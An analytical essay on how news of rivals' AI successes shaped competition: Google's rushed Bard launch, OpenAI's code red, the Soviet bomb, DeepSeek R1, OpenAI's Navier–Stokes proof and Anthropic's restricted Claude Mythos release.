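Google scores its products on several measures before release. Bloomberg, which spoke to 18 current and former employees, reported that Jen Gennai described the new standard at a meeting in December 2022. Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles, told its members that child safety still had to reach 100%. But she thought "80, 85 percent, or something" might now be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, because perfection would take too long. Employees also said that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment".

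The pressure came from the top, though the evidence is indirect. In a recording that the *Times* reviewed, Gennai tells her staff what Walker had told the Advanced Technology Review Council: Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI, and the executives should raise their concerns and then "get in line". Some of them answered that they would keep to their safety standards.

Employees who tried Bard before its release found serious faults. One said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another said its answers on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee wrote on an internal message board, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong.

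In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended that Google not release Bard. According to the *Times*, Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Gennai told the *Times* that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks to the list. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders decided on "a limited experimental launch" with safeguards and disclaimers. Neither side disputes that specialists objected and that senior managers released Bard anyway.

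Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said responsible AI remained a top priority, although the team working on it had lost at least three members in the January layoffs. Pichai defended the Green Lane as a way to remove bottlenecks in a large company, and told Hard Fork that Google could have released some products earlier but was taking its time. His choice of a weaker model for Bard partly supports him, and some employees considered Bard safer than its competitors. CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* reported that a few employees had quit over the pace of the rollout, some because they thought it was too slow and others too fast.

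The employees who spoke to journalists were probably unhappier than most, and some may have spoken to both Bloomberg and the *Times*. Many of their complaints also predated ChatGPT, and Google's internal checks were already weak before December 2022. Google had pushed out the leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in December 2020 and February 2021, after a dispute that began with a paper on the dangers of large language models. In January 2022 it refused to let another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, publish a critical paper. Ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products.

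But before ChatGPT, when Google had doubts about a chatbot, it usually kept it inside the company. Employees had similar worries about Meena in 2020 and Bard in 2023, but Google released only Bard. Three years of technical progress may explain some of the difference, since Bard was presumably a better chatbot. It cannot explain the fairness threshold or the slide about recalibrating risk, because those were changes in what Google would accept.

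### Pichai and the code red

"I did not issue a code red," Pichai told Hard Fork in March 2023, laughing. He said other people had probably sent emails announcing one, and that he was asking teams "to move with urgency". The first *Times* article had reported only that Google's management declared the code red, which is compatible with his answer. He denies the January article's claim that he declared it himself. It matters little to the history who chose the words, because nobody disputes that Google reassigned staff and called in its founders.

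He told Hard Fork that he was surprised by how much users liked ChatGPT. OpenAI's technical progress "wasn't a surprise at all", he said, because he knew how good its people were and had followed GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yet when an interviewer asked about Google's competitors in September 2022, he had listed several large companies and left out OpenAI. He thought Google had perhaps looked more at where such models go wrong, while users saw their potential. This is consistent with what Dean said within two weeks of the launch, before the company had any story to maintain about having missed its chance.

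Pichai's explanation of why Google had waited became firmer over time. In 2023, Kevin Roose, the other host, asked how much safety had held Bard back and how much the product itself had. Pichai began his answer with "It's tough to say." In the April 2026 Cheeky Pint interview, he said the version of LaMDA he saw was so much more toxic that Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) simplified this into an account of Google delaying its launch for safety.

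Google's chief executive said the company had a higher standard of quality because of its search engine, and that it lacked a complete version of LaMDA trained with human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. He also thought Google might have missed a signal from programming, where OpenAI could watch its models improve through its work with GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service for software developers. These reasons are believable, and Dean's remarks from 2022 support the one about quality. But Google was doing well by 2026, which made it easier for its chief executive to attribute the delay to high standards.

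### Nadella's dance

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly hoped Google would react when he introduced the new Bing in February 2023. As Roose recounted it to Pichai, Nadella called Google the 800-pound gorilla of search and said Microsoft's product would make it want to come out and dance. Pichai replied that Nadella had probably put it that way so that journalists would ask him about it. He also found it "a bit ironic" for a company of Microsoft's size to call anyone else a gorilla.

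The remark is unusually clear evidence of intent, because companies seldom say that they want to provoke a competitor. Nadella may have enjoyed the moment, but he also had a plausible commercial motive. Google earned most of its money from search advertising and had more to lose than Microsoft if people came to prefer chatbots, so Microsoft could gain from forcing the change even if Google followed quickly.

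But Nadella was talking about Bing, about seven weeks after the *Times* had reported Google's code red, so his words aren't evidence of what OpenAI wanted when it released ChatGPT. OpenAI's employees had expected far fewer users than they got, and the investor Elad Gil, who spoke to some of the people involved, remembers "a little bit of a buried launch". None of this suggests that OpenAI planned to alarm Google. Pichai did not think OpenAI had been reckless, and he found its argument for early release, that society needs time to adapt, reasonable.

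Microsoft also began pushing to use OpenAI's technology before ChatGPT's success. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and in the summer of 2022 Nadella got a private preview of OpenAI's newest model. He asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and write the result in English characters, and it "worked like a charm". He then pushed every product team to adopt the technology. In October, still before ChatGPT's release, Microsoft moved most of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups. ChatGPT's popularity then seems to have made the company hurry more. In March 2023 a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that worrying now about problems the company could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error".

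### What was new to Google

ChatGPT therefore mattered to Google mainly because it showed how many people wanted a chatbot and that a competitor was ready to release one that still made mistakes. Testing LaMDA with a small group could not have revealed either. Both discoveries weakened Google's reasons for waiting. Dean had worried about Google's reputation, but the public turned out to be fairly tolerant of errors, at least from a small company. While nobody else offered a popular chatbot, Google could also protect its search advertising business by holding back its own. After November 2022, people could leave for ChatGPT whether or not Google released anything, so waiting no longer protected much. Newton similarly said that Google had good reasons to wait, until OpenAI forced it to act.

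Google's tolerance for risk changed along with its speed. It already had the researchers and the model, LaMDA, which it had kept from the public mostly because it judged the model not good enough. That judgement was therefore the easiest thing to change. If ChatGPT had shown only that chatbots were technically possible, a rival might have needed to hire researchers and train a model, but it would have had no particular reason to lower its safety standards. Anthropic was in a similar position to Google, having also kept a chatbot, Claude, unreleased in 2022.

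ChatGPT did give Google some modest evidence about feasibility. It showed that a chatbot trained with human feedback could behave well enough for millions of strangers to use, and Google had no complete version of LaMDA trained this way, if Pichai's 2026 account is right. Google's researchers knew the method but may have doubted that it worked well enough, and a successful public release was better evidence that it did than another internal test.

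### OpenAI's code red

Three years later, OpenAI was alarmed in turn. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and some prominent users switched to it. *‘I’m not going back’* (Smith, 2025) reports that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, announced that he had used ChatGPT every day for three years but was not going back after two hours with Gemini 3. On Monday 1 December, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff the memo declaring a "code red". He called it "a critical time for ChatGPT", Fortune reported.

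Slashdot's *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' As Google Catches Up In AI Race*, quoting The Verge, reported that OpenAI had put on hold its work on advertising, shopping agents, health tools and an assistant called Pulse. Altman wanted staff to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable, better at adapting to each user and able to answer more questions. The people responsible for these improvements would hold a daily call, and he encouraged employees on other teams to transfer temporarily.

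Google had reacted to ChatGPT by spreading AI across its products, while OpenAI reacted to Gemini by dropping side projects to concentrate on one product. The difference makes sense given what each company had learned. In 2022 Google found out that people wanted a kind of product it did not offer, and it had dozens of services it could add one to. OpenAI already had the most famous chatbot in the world and found out that a competitor's model was winning over some of its users. The accounts of Altman's memo describe changes in priorities and staffing but do not mention shorter safety reviews or a higher tolerance for risk, so they provide no evidence that OpenAI made the second change that Google did.

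OpenAI also faced other pressures. Dozens of its top researchers had left for Meta and for Thinking Machines, a company founded by its former technology chief, Mira Murati. It was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed subscription revenue to grow. Putting off advertising was therefore a sacrifice, which suggests Altman took the threat seriously. Axios' *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* (2025) described other companies as nervous too, including the chipmaker Nvidia, which had begun loudly insisting that it was not worried about competition.

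Google kept gaining users after the memo. In May 2026 it said 900 million people were regularly using Gemini, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

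## How little does a rival need to learn?

Google could already build a chatbot when ChatGPT appeared, but other rivals have heard of a success they had not yet matched. This happened to the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb in 1945, to DeepSeek with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 2024, and to OpenAI with a famous mathematical problem in 2026. In each case, the rival learned of the success and the method at different times or by different routes, which makes it possible to ask what effect the news had by itself.

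### The Franck Report

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic bomb test, seven scientists on the American bomb project at the University of Chicago completed a secret report on what would happen once the world knew about the weapon. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that without an international agreement a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". The scientists thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

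The committee expected a race because it thought little of the science was secret. Russian physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power by 1940, and the committee believed they could retrace the American steps within a few years even if the United States hid everything it could. It also didn't expect the Americans to corner the world's uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and would probably find some of its own. Other governments still lacked certainty that a bomb would work.

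The committee weighed several ways of revealing the bomb. Dropping it on Japan without warning might bring military gains, but would make it hard for other countries to trust an American offer to give the weapon up. The scientists preferred that the United States explode a bomb in a desert or on a barren island before United Nations representatives, and offer to renounce the weapon under international supervision. The United States might still use the bomb against Japan afterwards if the United Nations approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

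If no agreement was likely, the committee thought the United States had even more reason to wait. Other nations would then join the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork", while the Americans took the five or six years they needed to build a large stockpile. This is an early argument for withholding the fact that something is feasible, apart from how to do it. The committee assumed rivals could work out the method, and hoped doubt about whether it would work would keep them from spending heavily on it.

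The edited text, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), also contains two objections to waiting. Without a demonstration, Americans might not support further work on the bomb, so the country could waste the time it had gained. Other nations might already know about the project, in which case a delay would only make them more suspicious. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the versions and could not tell who had made some of the changes. He did find that the bomb project's censors had cut a sentence from the published version. In that sentence, the scientists said that the way the world first learned of the weapons was of "great, perhaps fateful importance".

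### What Hiroshima changed in Moscow

Other nations already knew. A Soviet agent in London reported in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarizes a history by the Stanford political scientist David Holloway. According to The New York Review of Books, Soviet intelligence also obtained the Maud Report, in which a committee of scientists told the British government that a bomb was feasible. In September 1942 Stalin allowed nuclear research to resume to find out whether the British scientists were right. Later the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, passed on a sketch of the weapon with its main dimensions. He also explained implosion, which squeezes nuclear material with ordinary explosives until it detonates.

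By the summer of 1945, Soviet scientists had a good deal of information about methods, and Fuchs had even reported a planned date for the American test, but Soviet leaders still felt no urgency. A secret-police officer quoted by Carnegie Quarterly said that Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected the reports were a trick to draw the Soviet Union into enormous spending on work that "had no future". The historian of science Shapin (2021) writes in *Loose Talk* that Hiroshima let out "the biggest secret", which was that an atomic bomb was possible. That is right for most of the world, but for Beria the bombing was chiefly proof that his own agents had been telling the truth, because an enemy could hardly fake the destruction of a city.

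Two days after Hiroshima, Stalin told the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, that Soviet scientists had tried to make a bomb and had not succeeded. According to the American record, which appears in The Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?*, Harriman replied that the work had taken enormous installations and cost over two billion dollars. Stalin therefore knew roughly what it would cost to follow, and this did not deter him.

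On 20 August 1945 the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), which Stalin chaired, issued a decree creating a Special Committee under Beria to supervise all work on atomic energy, from finding uranium to building a bomb. The decree also set up a directorate to run the laboratories and factories, and moved the munitions minister from his post to lead it. No other organisation could interfere with the directorate or ask about its work without special permission. Stalin told the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." By 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb.

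Hiroshima thus changed the project's priority far more than it changed what Soviet scientists knew. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, writes that Stalin turned a research programme into a high-priority industrial one only after the bombing. The bombing was probably not the only reason. The war was ending, which freed engineers and money, and Stalin feared that an American monopoly would let the United States dictate the peace. But Germany had surrendered in May, and the decree came two weeks after Hiroshima.

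Stalin wanted more than proof that a bomb was feasible. In the last point of the decree, he ordered Beria to gather more complete foreign intelligence about the uranium industry and atomic bombs. In January 1946, according to the Wilson Center, he told Kurchatov to work "quickly in the crude basic manner" and to rely on what the spies had collected. Days after Hiroshima, the American government itself published the Smyth Report, a history of the bomb project that covered the basic techniques for making nuclear explosives. Shapin notes that Soviet scientists read it avidly in translation.

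The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the decree. The Franck committee's estimate of three or four years was close, partly because the spies sped up the Soviet work. Holloway reports estimates that the Soviet Union would otherwise have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, so stolen information about methods saved perhaps two or three years.

The Soviet Union began its crash programme to build an atomic bomb knowing that one would work, and it already had a design. It still took slightly longer than the three and a half years the Americans had needed. The historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, argues that the physics was comparatively easy and that shortages of ore and heavy industry did most to slow the Soviet project. An American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Gordin adds that no country since has beaten the American time.

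### What o1 gave away

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, but tried to keep part of the method to itself. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement, outlined the approach. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and is rewarded for success, to improve the model's "chain of thought", the intermediate steps it writes out on the way to an answer.

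OpenAI also published two graphs showing that o1's score on a mathematics exam rose smoothly with more training and with more time spent thinking. On the 2024 exam, which is used to select strong American high-school students, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model.

A well-equipped rival could learn from this which direction to take and that spending more on it would probably bring better results, but not which problems OpenAI had used for training or exactly what the training had rewarded. OpenAI published o1's reasoning on a few sample problems but showed ordinary users only a summary. Its stated reasons included user experience, the hope of monitoring the model's thoughts for signs of manipulation, and "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive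 advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want others to train models on reasoning it had paid to develop.

The outline was enough to get other researchers started. In December 2024, the AI researcher Irpan (2024) wrote that anyone who believed in scaling and had not experimented with this approach after o1's release "is not a serious person". He was exaggerating, but three months earlier few people would have called the approach obvious to try.

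### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025 (Live Science, *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months*, 2025), four months after o1's announcement. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on five of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Marc Andreessen called R1 a Sputnik moment.

DeepSeek shared much more than OpenAI had. Anyone could download R1, and DeepSeek described the training in a paper, a revised and peer-reviewed version of which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the training rewarded R1 for reaching correct answers and did not require it to imitate worked solutions chosen by people. DeepSeek saved computing power by using group relative policy optimization, in which the model answers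 the same question several times and the training favours answers that score above the group's average. This meant DeepSeek did not have to train a second model to judge the answers.

DeepSeek had introduced that technique in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1. It also had a strong general model to start from, which had cost about $6 million to train. Turning that model into R1 cost only another $294,000. So DeepSeek already had most of what it needed, and o1's announcement gave it a strong reason to apply the technique to that model, if it was not doing so already.

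OpenAI's outline was probably most useful to laboratories that could fill in the rest themselves, while DeepSeek's paper was useful to almost anyone in the field. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another".

### The allegations of copying

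DeepSeek may also have had help from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can transfer some of the stronger model's ability without revealing how its makers produced it. If DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, it had more to work with than its own skill and the knowledge that such a model was possible.

Within days of R1's release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he gave no details, Fortune (2025) reported. DeepSeek later denied, in its exchanges with *Nature*'s referees, that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that the underlying model had learned from the web, and so from whatever AI-written text was already there.

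One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek was right. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that the published method was probably good enough without OpenAI's outputs. This is the most useful evidence in the dispute because it does not depend on trusting either company, though it does not establish whether DeepSeek used those outputs. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek would have had trouble copying it in bulk, although it could have copied final answers.

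American companies made more detailed accusations a year later. In a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security reported that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. These disclosures make the original accusation somewhat more plausible. But OpenAI's memo was about the training of R1's successor, and copying in 2026 would not show that DeepSeek had also copied in 2024.

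R1 is therefore good evidence that a capable lab could follow o1 without seeing its hidden reasoning, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek followed it without help from OpenAI's models.

### A rumour in September 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI pursued a result on the Navier–Stokes problem because it had heard that someone else had one. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force.

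According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a much stronger internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Sam Altman wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The researchers ran the new model on every Millennium problem still open.

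OpenAI ran the model as a large number of agents, which could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. Groups of agents worked on different versions of each problem, some of them easier. About 100 agents took some 50 hours to prove blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed the best ideas from group to group. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

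OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens (roughly, pieces of words) the agents produced across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The rumour was exaggerated. It was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating with him privately. With the help of several companies' models, they had proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They had not solved Navier–Stokes, though they believed they had a proof for an easier version, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The responses of OpenAI and Beria both depended on what they believed. OpenAI solved the problem after hearing, wrongly, that somebody else already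 had, while Beria had received accurate and detailed reports for years and had not believed them.

OpenAI says the sudden improvement in its model also inspired the effort, and it would probably have tested such a model on famous open problems before long even without the rumour.

### The word "forced"

Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had heard only that somebody had succeeded. In a statement on 7 September, he wrote that news of the pair's progress had reached the company before it began work. On a call the day before, OpenAI's researchers had told him that their model had proved blowup for the "forced" Navier–Stokes equations, which include an outside force.

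Buckmaster took the word as a warning sign. He and Alpöge had quietly chosen the forced route, he knew of almost nobody else on it, and he did not think anyone would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. The pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions, and says he got no answer. He added that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether OpenAI had used their data, and was not accusing anyone.

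If OpenAI had heard that the forced route was working, it would have learned something about the method from the word "forced" alone. That could have been valuable because, according to Quanta Magazine, most specialists were using computer-assisted techniques on these problems. Two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had instead layered an infinite series of well-behaved solutions to build one that blows up, but their method needed an outside force too irregular for the prize rules. Anyone who learned that the pair had overcome this obstacle would have known which approach to pursue.

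OpenAI denied using the pair's work. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," said Sébastien Bubeck, one of its mathematicians, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The company says it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which include an outside force. A laboratory that can try every version at once has less need of a tip about the right one, because the tip would mainly save computing time. OpenAI's Euler proof also had no outside force, so it was a different result from the pair's. The agents could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach in the published literature, which would explain a resemblance without any leak.

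Some points remain in Buckmaster's favour. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, although Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". OpenAI's account gives no figures for how it divided the agents between the versions, and no date for when it began to favour the forced ones. On 8 September, OpenAI conceded that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months, a period that included the pair's August breakthrough, could not have influenced the model.

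On the public evidence, the rumour, the published literature and a very strong model are enough to explain what happened, and nobody has shown that OpenAI had anything else to go on. The dated prompts would be the best test of whether it did, and OpenAI says it offered to show them to the pair.

The two sides also argued over credit. Axios reported that Buckmaster alleged Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority. It credits them with the forced Euler result and does not intend to claim the prize money.

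The pair also changed their plans, publishing early after word of their progress reached OpenAI. They had wanted to spend longer on a readable version of their proofs, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers could "only be described as AI slop".

### When news of success is enough

| Rival | What it knew before | What it learned | What it already had | Time to its own result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
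| Soviet Union, 1945 | The American project and much of the bomb's design | The bomb worked, and the United States would use it | Good physicists and control of a whole economy, but too little uranium and industry | Four years |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | How to train language models and apply reinforcement learning to them | Long reasoning improved steadily with more training and more thinking time | A strong base model, engineers and chips | Four months |
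| OpenAI, 2026 | The official problem and the published research | Somebody had supposedly solved it | A much stronger model and enormous computing power | Four days |

How long each rival took depended mainly on what it still had to do. The Soviet Union knew the most about the method but took the longest, because it needed mines, reactors and factories, which no amount of information could replace. DeepSeek had to run a new kind of training on equipment it already owned. OpenAI, if its account is right, heard the least and took four days, because it only had to set its agents to work on a problem.

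A rival wants more proof when a failed attempt would cost more. Beria feared wasting a large part of a wartime economy on a trick, so he had good reason to distrust even detailed reports. OpenAI risked a few million dollars and some days of computing, so it could afford to act on gossip. Economists who model research races study how such news changes a competitor's estimate of its own chances. When an attempt is this cheap, that estimate does not have to rise far to justify trying.

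A rival that lacks the method also needs a way to tell whether an attempt has worked. Lean can check a proof line by line, and a program can compare a model's answer to an exam question with the correct one. OpenAI's agents, and DeepSeek's models during training, could therefore make many attempts and keep what worked, without instructions from anyone who had already succeeded. Bomb designers, by contrast, could not explode thousands of prototypes to see which was best.

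News of success alone is enough when the rival believes it, already has the people and equipment, and can find the method by a search whose results are easy to check. Navier–Stokes is the only one of these cases that may meet all these conditions, since DeepSeek also had OpenAI's outline and the Soviet Union had stolen designs. More cases are likely to meet them as AI systems take over more of the searching, because a company with enough computing power can then find a method for itself soon after hearing that one exists. Even so, OpenAI responded to the same rumour by also assigning agents to the other open Millennium problems, and it announced no solution to any of them before moving those agents to Navier–Stokes.

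## Can a developer warn or hold back without provoking rivals?

A rumour can be enough for a rival to start work, so a developer that wants to avoid a race has good reason to say nothing about what its systems can do. But people cannot prepare for dangers they don't know about. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude, has handled this conflict in different ways. In 2022 it did not release a model it had trained. In April 2026 it announced a powerful model but gave it only to chosen organisations. In November 2026 it let outside evaluators publish their conclusions about its research without most of the evidence.

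### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It explained why a year later in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company generally did not publish research on making AI more capable because it did not want to speed up progress, and it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)". So Anthropic worried about revealing what was possible as well as how to do it.

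In the same statement, Anthropic warned that rapid progress might set off races in which companies or countries deploy systems they cannot trust. But it also thought that some safety problems would appear only in the largest models, and that a laboratory far behind its competitors could not study them. Keeping Claude private allowed it to do that research without showing competitors how good the model was.

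OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, six to nine months after Anthropic had trained Claude. By March 2023 Anthropic was deploying Claude too, because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. Anthropic's silence could therefore have delayed the race between public chatbots by at most six to nine months. The delay may have been shorter, since few people had heard of Anthropic in 2022 and a release of Claude that summer might not have attracted as much attention as ChatGPT did. A developer that stays silent can only delay the news until a less cautious competitor shows something similar.

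It is also unclear how well Anthropic kept Claude's abilities secret. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter gave the company credit for passing up the investment and publicity that an early release could have brought. Another thought OpenAI's employees had heard about Claude's abilities. This commenter's best guess, with about 30% confidence, was that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because somebody had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The evidence is thin, but if the guess is right, Anthropic helped prompt ChatGPT's release even though it had held Claude back from the public.

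Anthropic also wrote in the 2023 statement that if AI safety proved close to impossible, its role would be to collect evidence of the danger and "sound the alarm". But few people will believe a warning about a model's abilities without some demonstration of them, so a company that discovers a dangerous ability has to choose between warning people and not provoking rivals.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

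Anthropic faced that choice when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). This general-purpose model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It chose a restricted release, announcing the model but giving access only to chosen users. These were eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses, with up to $100 million in free credits.

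Anthropic argued that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", so defenders needed to start repairing their software before attackers had similar tools. The programmer Simon Willison agreed in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the software industry needed the time.

Anthropic could have told its partners in private, but with more than 50 organisations involved, the news would probably have got out. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark published a better argument for announcing it, translated in *Claude Mythos* from the newsletter ChinaTalk. The pseudonymous author argued that people would defend themselves only if the threat was made public, but that opening the model to everyone could set off a chain of disasters. The author added that "nobody knows yet" whether that judgment is correct.

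Rivals learned a good deal from the announcement. Anthropic published test results showing that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on several kinds of programming task. It also explained that the model's skill at finding flaws came from its general ability to write code and reason. Rivals could therefore expect similar skills to appear, without a special method for cybersecurity, if they kept improving their models at programming, as every large AI company was already trying to do. Anthropic had revealed a little of its method, though probably nothing its competitors had not suspected.

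The restricted release kept the model's output from rivals, although Google, a competitor, was one of the eleven partners with access. Founder Park, a sister publication of GeekPark, argued that once companies stop selling their best models openly, laboratories that trail behind will be unable to distil them and will struggle even to find out how those models solve problems. If distillation has helped Chinese companies as much as their American competitors allege, a restricted release could slow them considerably.

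Anthropic also used the announcement to argue for racing. It wrote that the new capabilities were another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", which an official in Beijing would be unlikely to read as a call for restraint.

### Defence and pursuit

OpenAI responded to Mythos by expanding its existing scheme of trusted access to its models for cybersecurity work, and Sam Altman criticised Anthropic's announcement. The expansion was partly a defensive measure, because it gave better tools to people who repair software, but it was also ordinary competition with Anthropic for the same customers.

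In China, ChinaTalk found "slightly-grudging esteem" for Anthropic and few people who openly doubted its claims about the model, though some doubted its motives. Founder Park imagined Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offering protection from hackers to companies that shared his values, in order of how much they paid, and remarked that "collecting protection money makes money too". Anthropic did plan to charge for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much Anthropic meant to warn people and how much it meant to advertise, because a warning that people believe does both.

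Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC had a more practical complaint, that Anthropic had left Chinese companies out of Glasswing even though Chinese banks, power companies and government offices use much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws. The analysts expected that Chinese organizations would have to find and repair the flaws themselves, more slowly and at greater cost, while the gap between Chinese and foreign security technology widened.

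They overstated the problem a little. When the maintainers of open-source software repair a flaw, anyone can install the repair, and Anthropic said maintainers had already fixed all three of the flaws it described on 7 April. But Glasswing's partners could also use the model to examine their own private systems, and Chinese companies could not. That gave China a defensive reason to build its own equivalent of Mythos, though such a model could also find flaws for attackers. Unlike installing a repair, building one would be pursuit as well as defence.

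In June the Chinese security company 360 claimed to have an equivalent of Mythos. If the claim was true, 360 had probably begun the work before Mythos was announced in April, since two months is very little time to build and test a model. If it was exaggerated, Mythos had changed the company's advertising more than its capabilities. Either way, the claim is weak evidence that the announcement started a new project.

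The same month, Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Z.ai had sold shares in Hong Kong in January with a business plan based on selling access to its models, so it was trying to improve them well before 7 April. Mythos gave Z.ai a new standard to measure itself against and may also have made it hurry or spend more, but Tang's remark does not show that it hurried or spent more.

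Governments reacted mainly by considering controls on their own companies. ChinaTalk says Mythos's potential for harm drove the White House to create a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models", which in effect requires developers to get the government's agreement before a release. On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Later that month Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must build systems for early warning and emergency response, though he also praised openness.

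Beijing's practice had changed less than its language. One of the newsletter's writers noted that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had both come out after Mythos, apparently without close official scrutiny. The writers disagreed about what would happen when a Chinese company matched Mythos. One put a 65% chance on a restricted release similar to Glasswing, and two others put it at 45%. A fourth thought the government would most likely keep such a model secret. A restricted release would mean that Chinese officials were copying Anthropic's caution, and would show that rivals can copy restraint as well as products.

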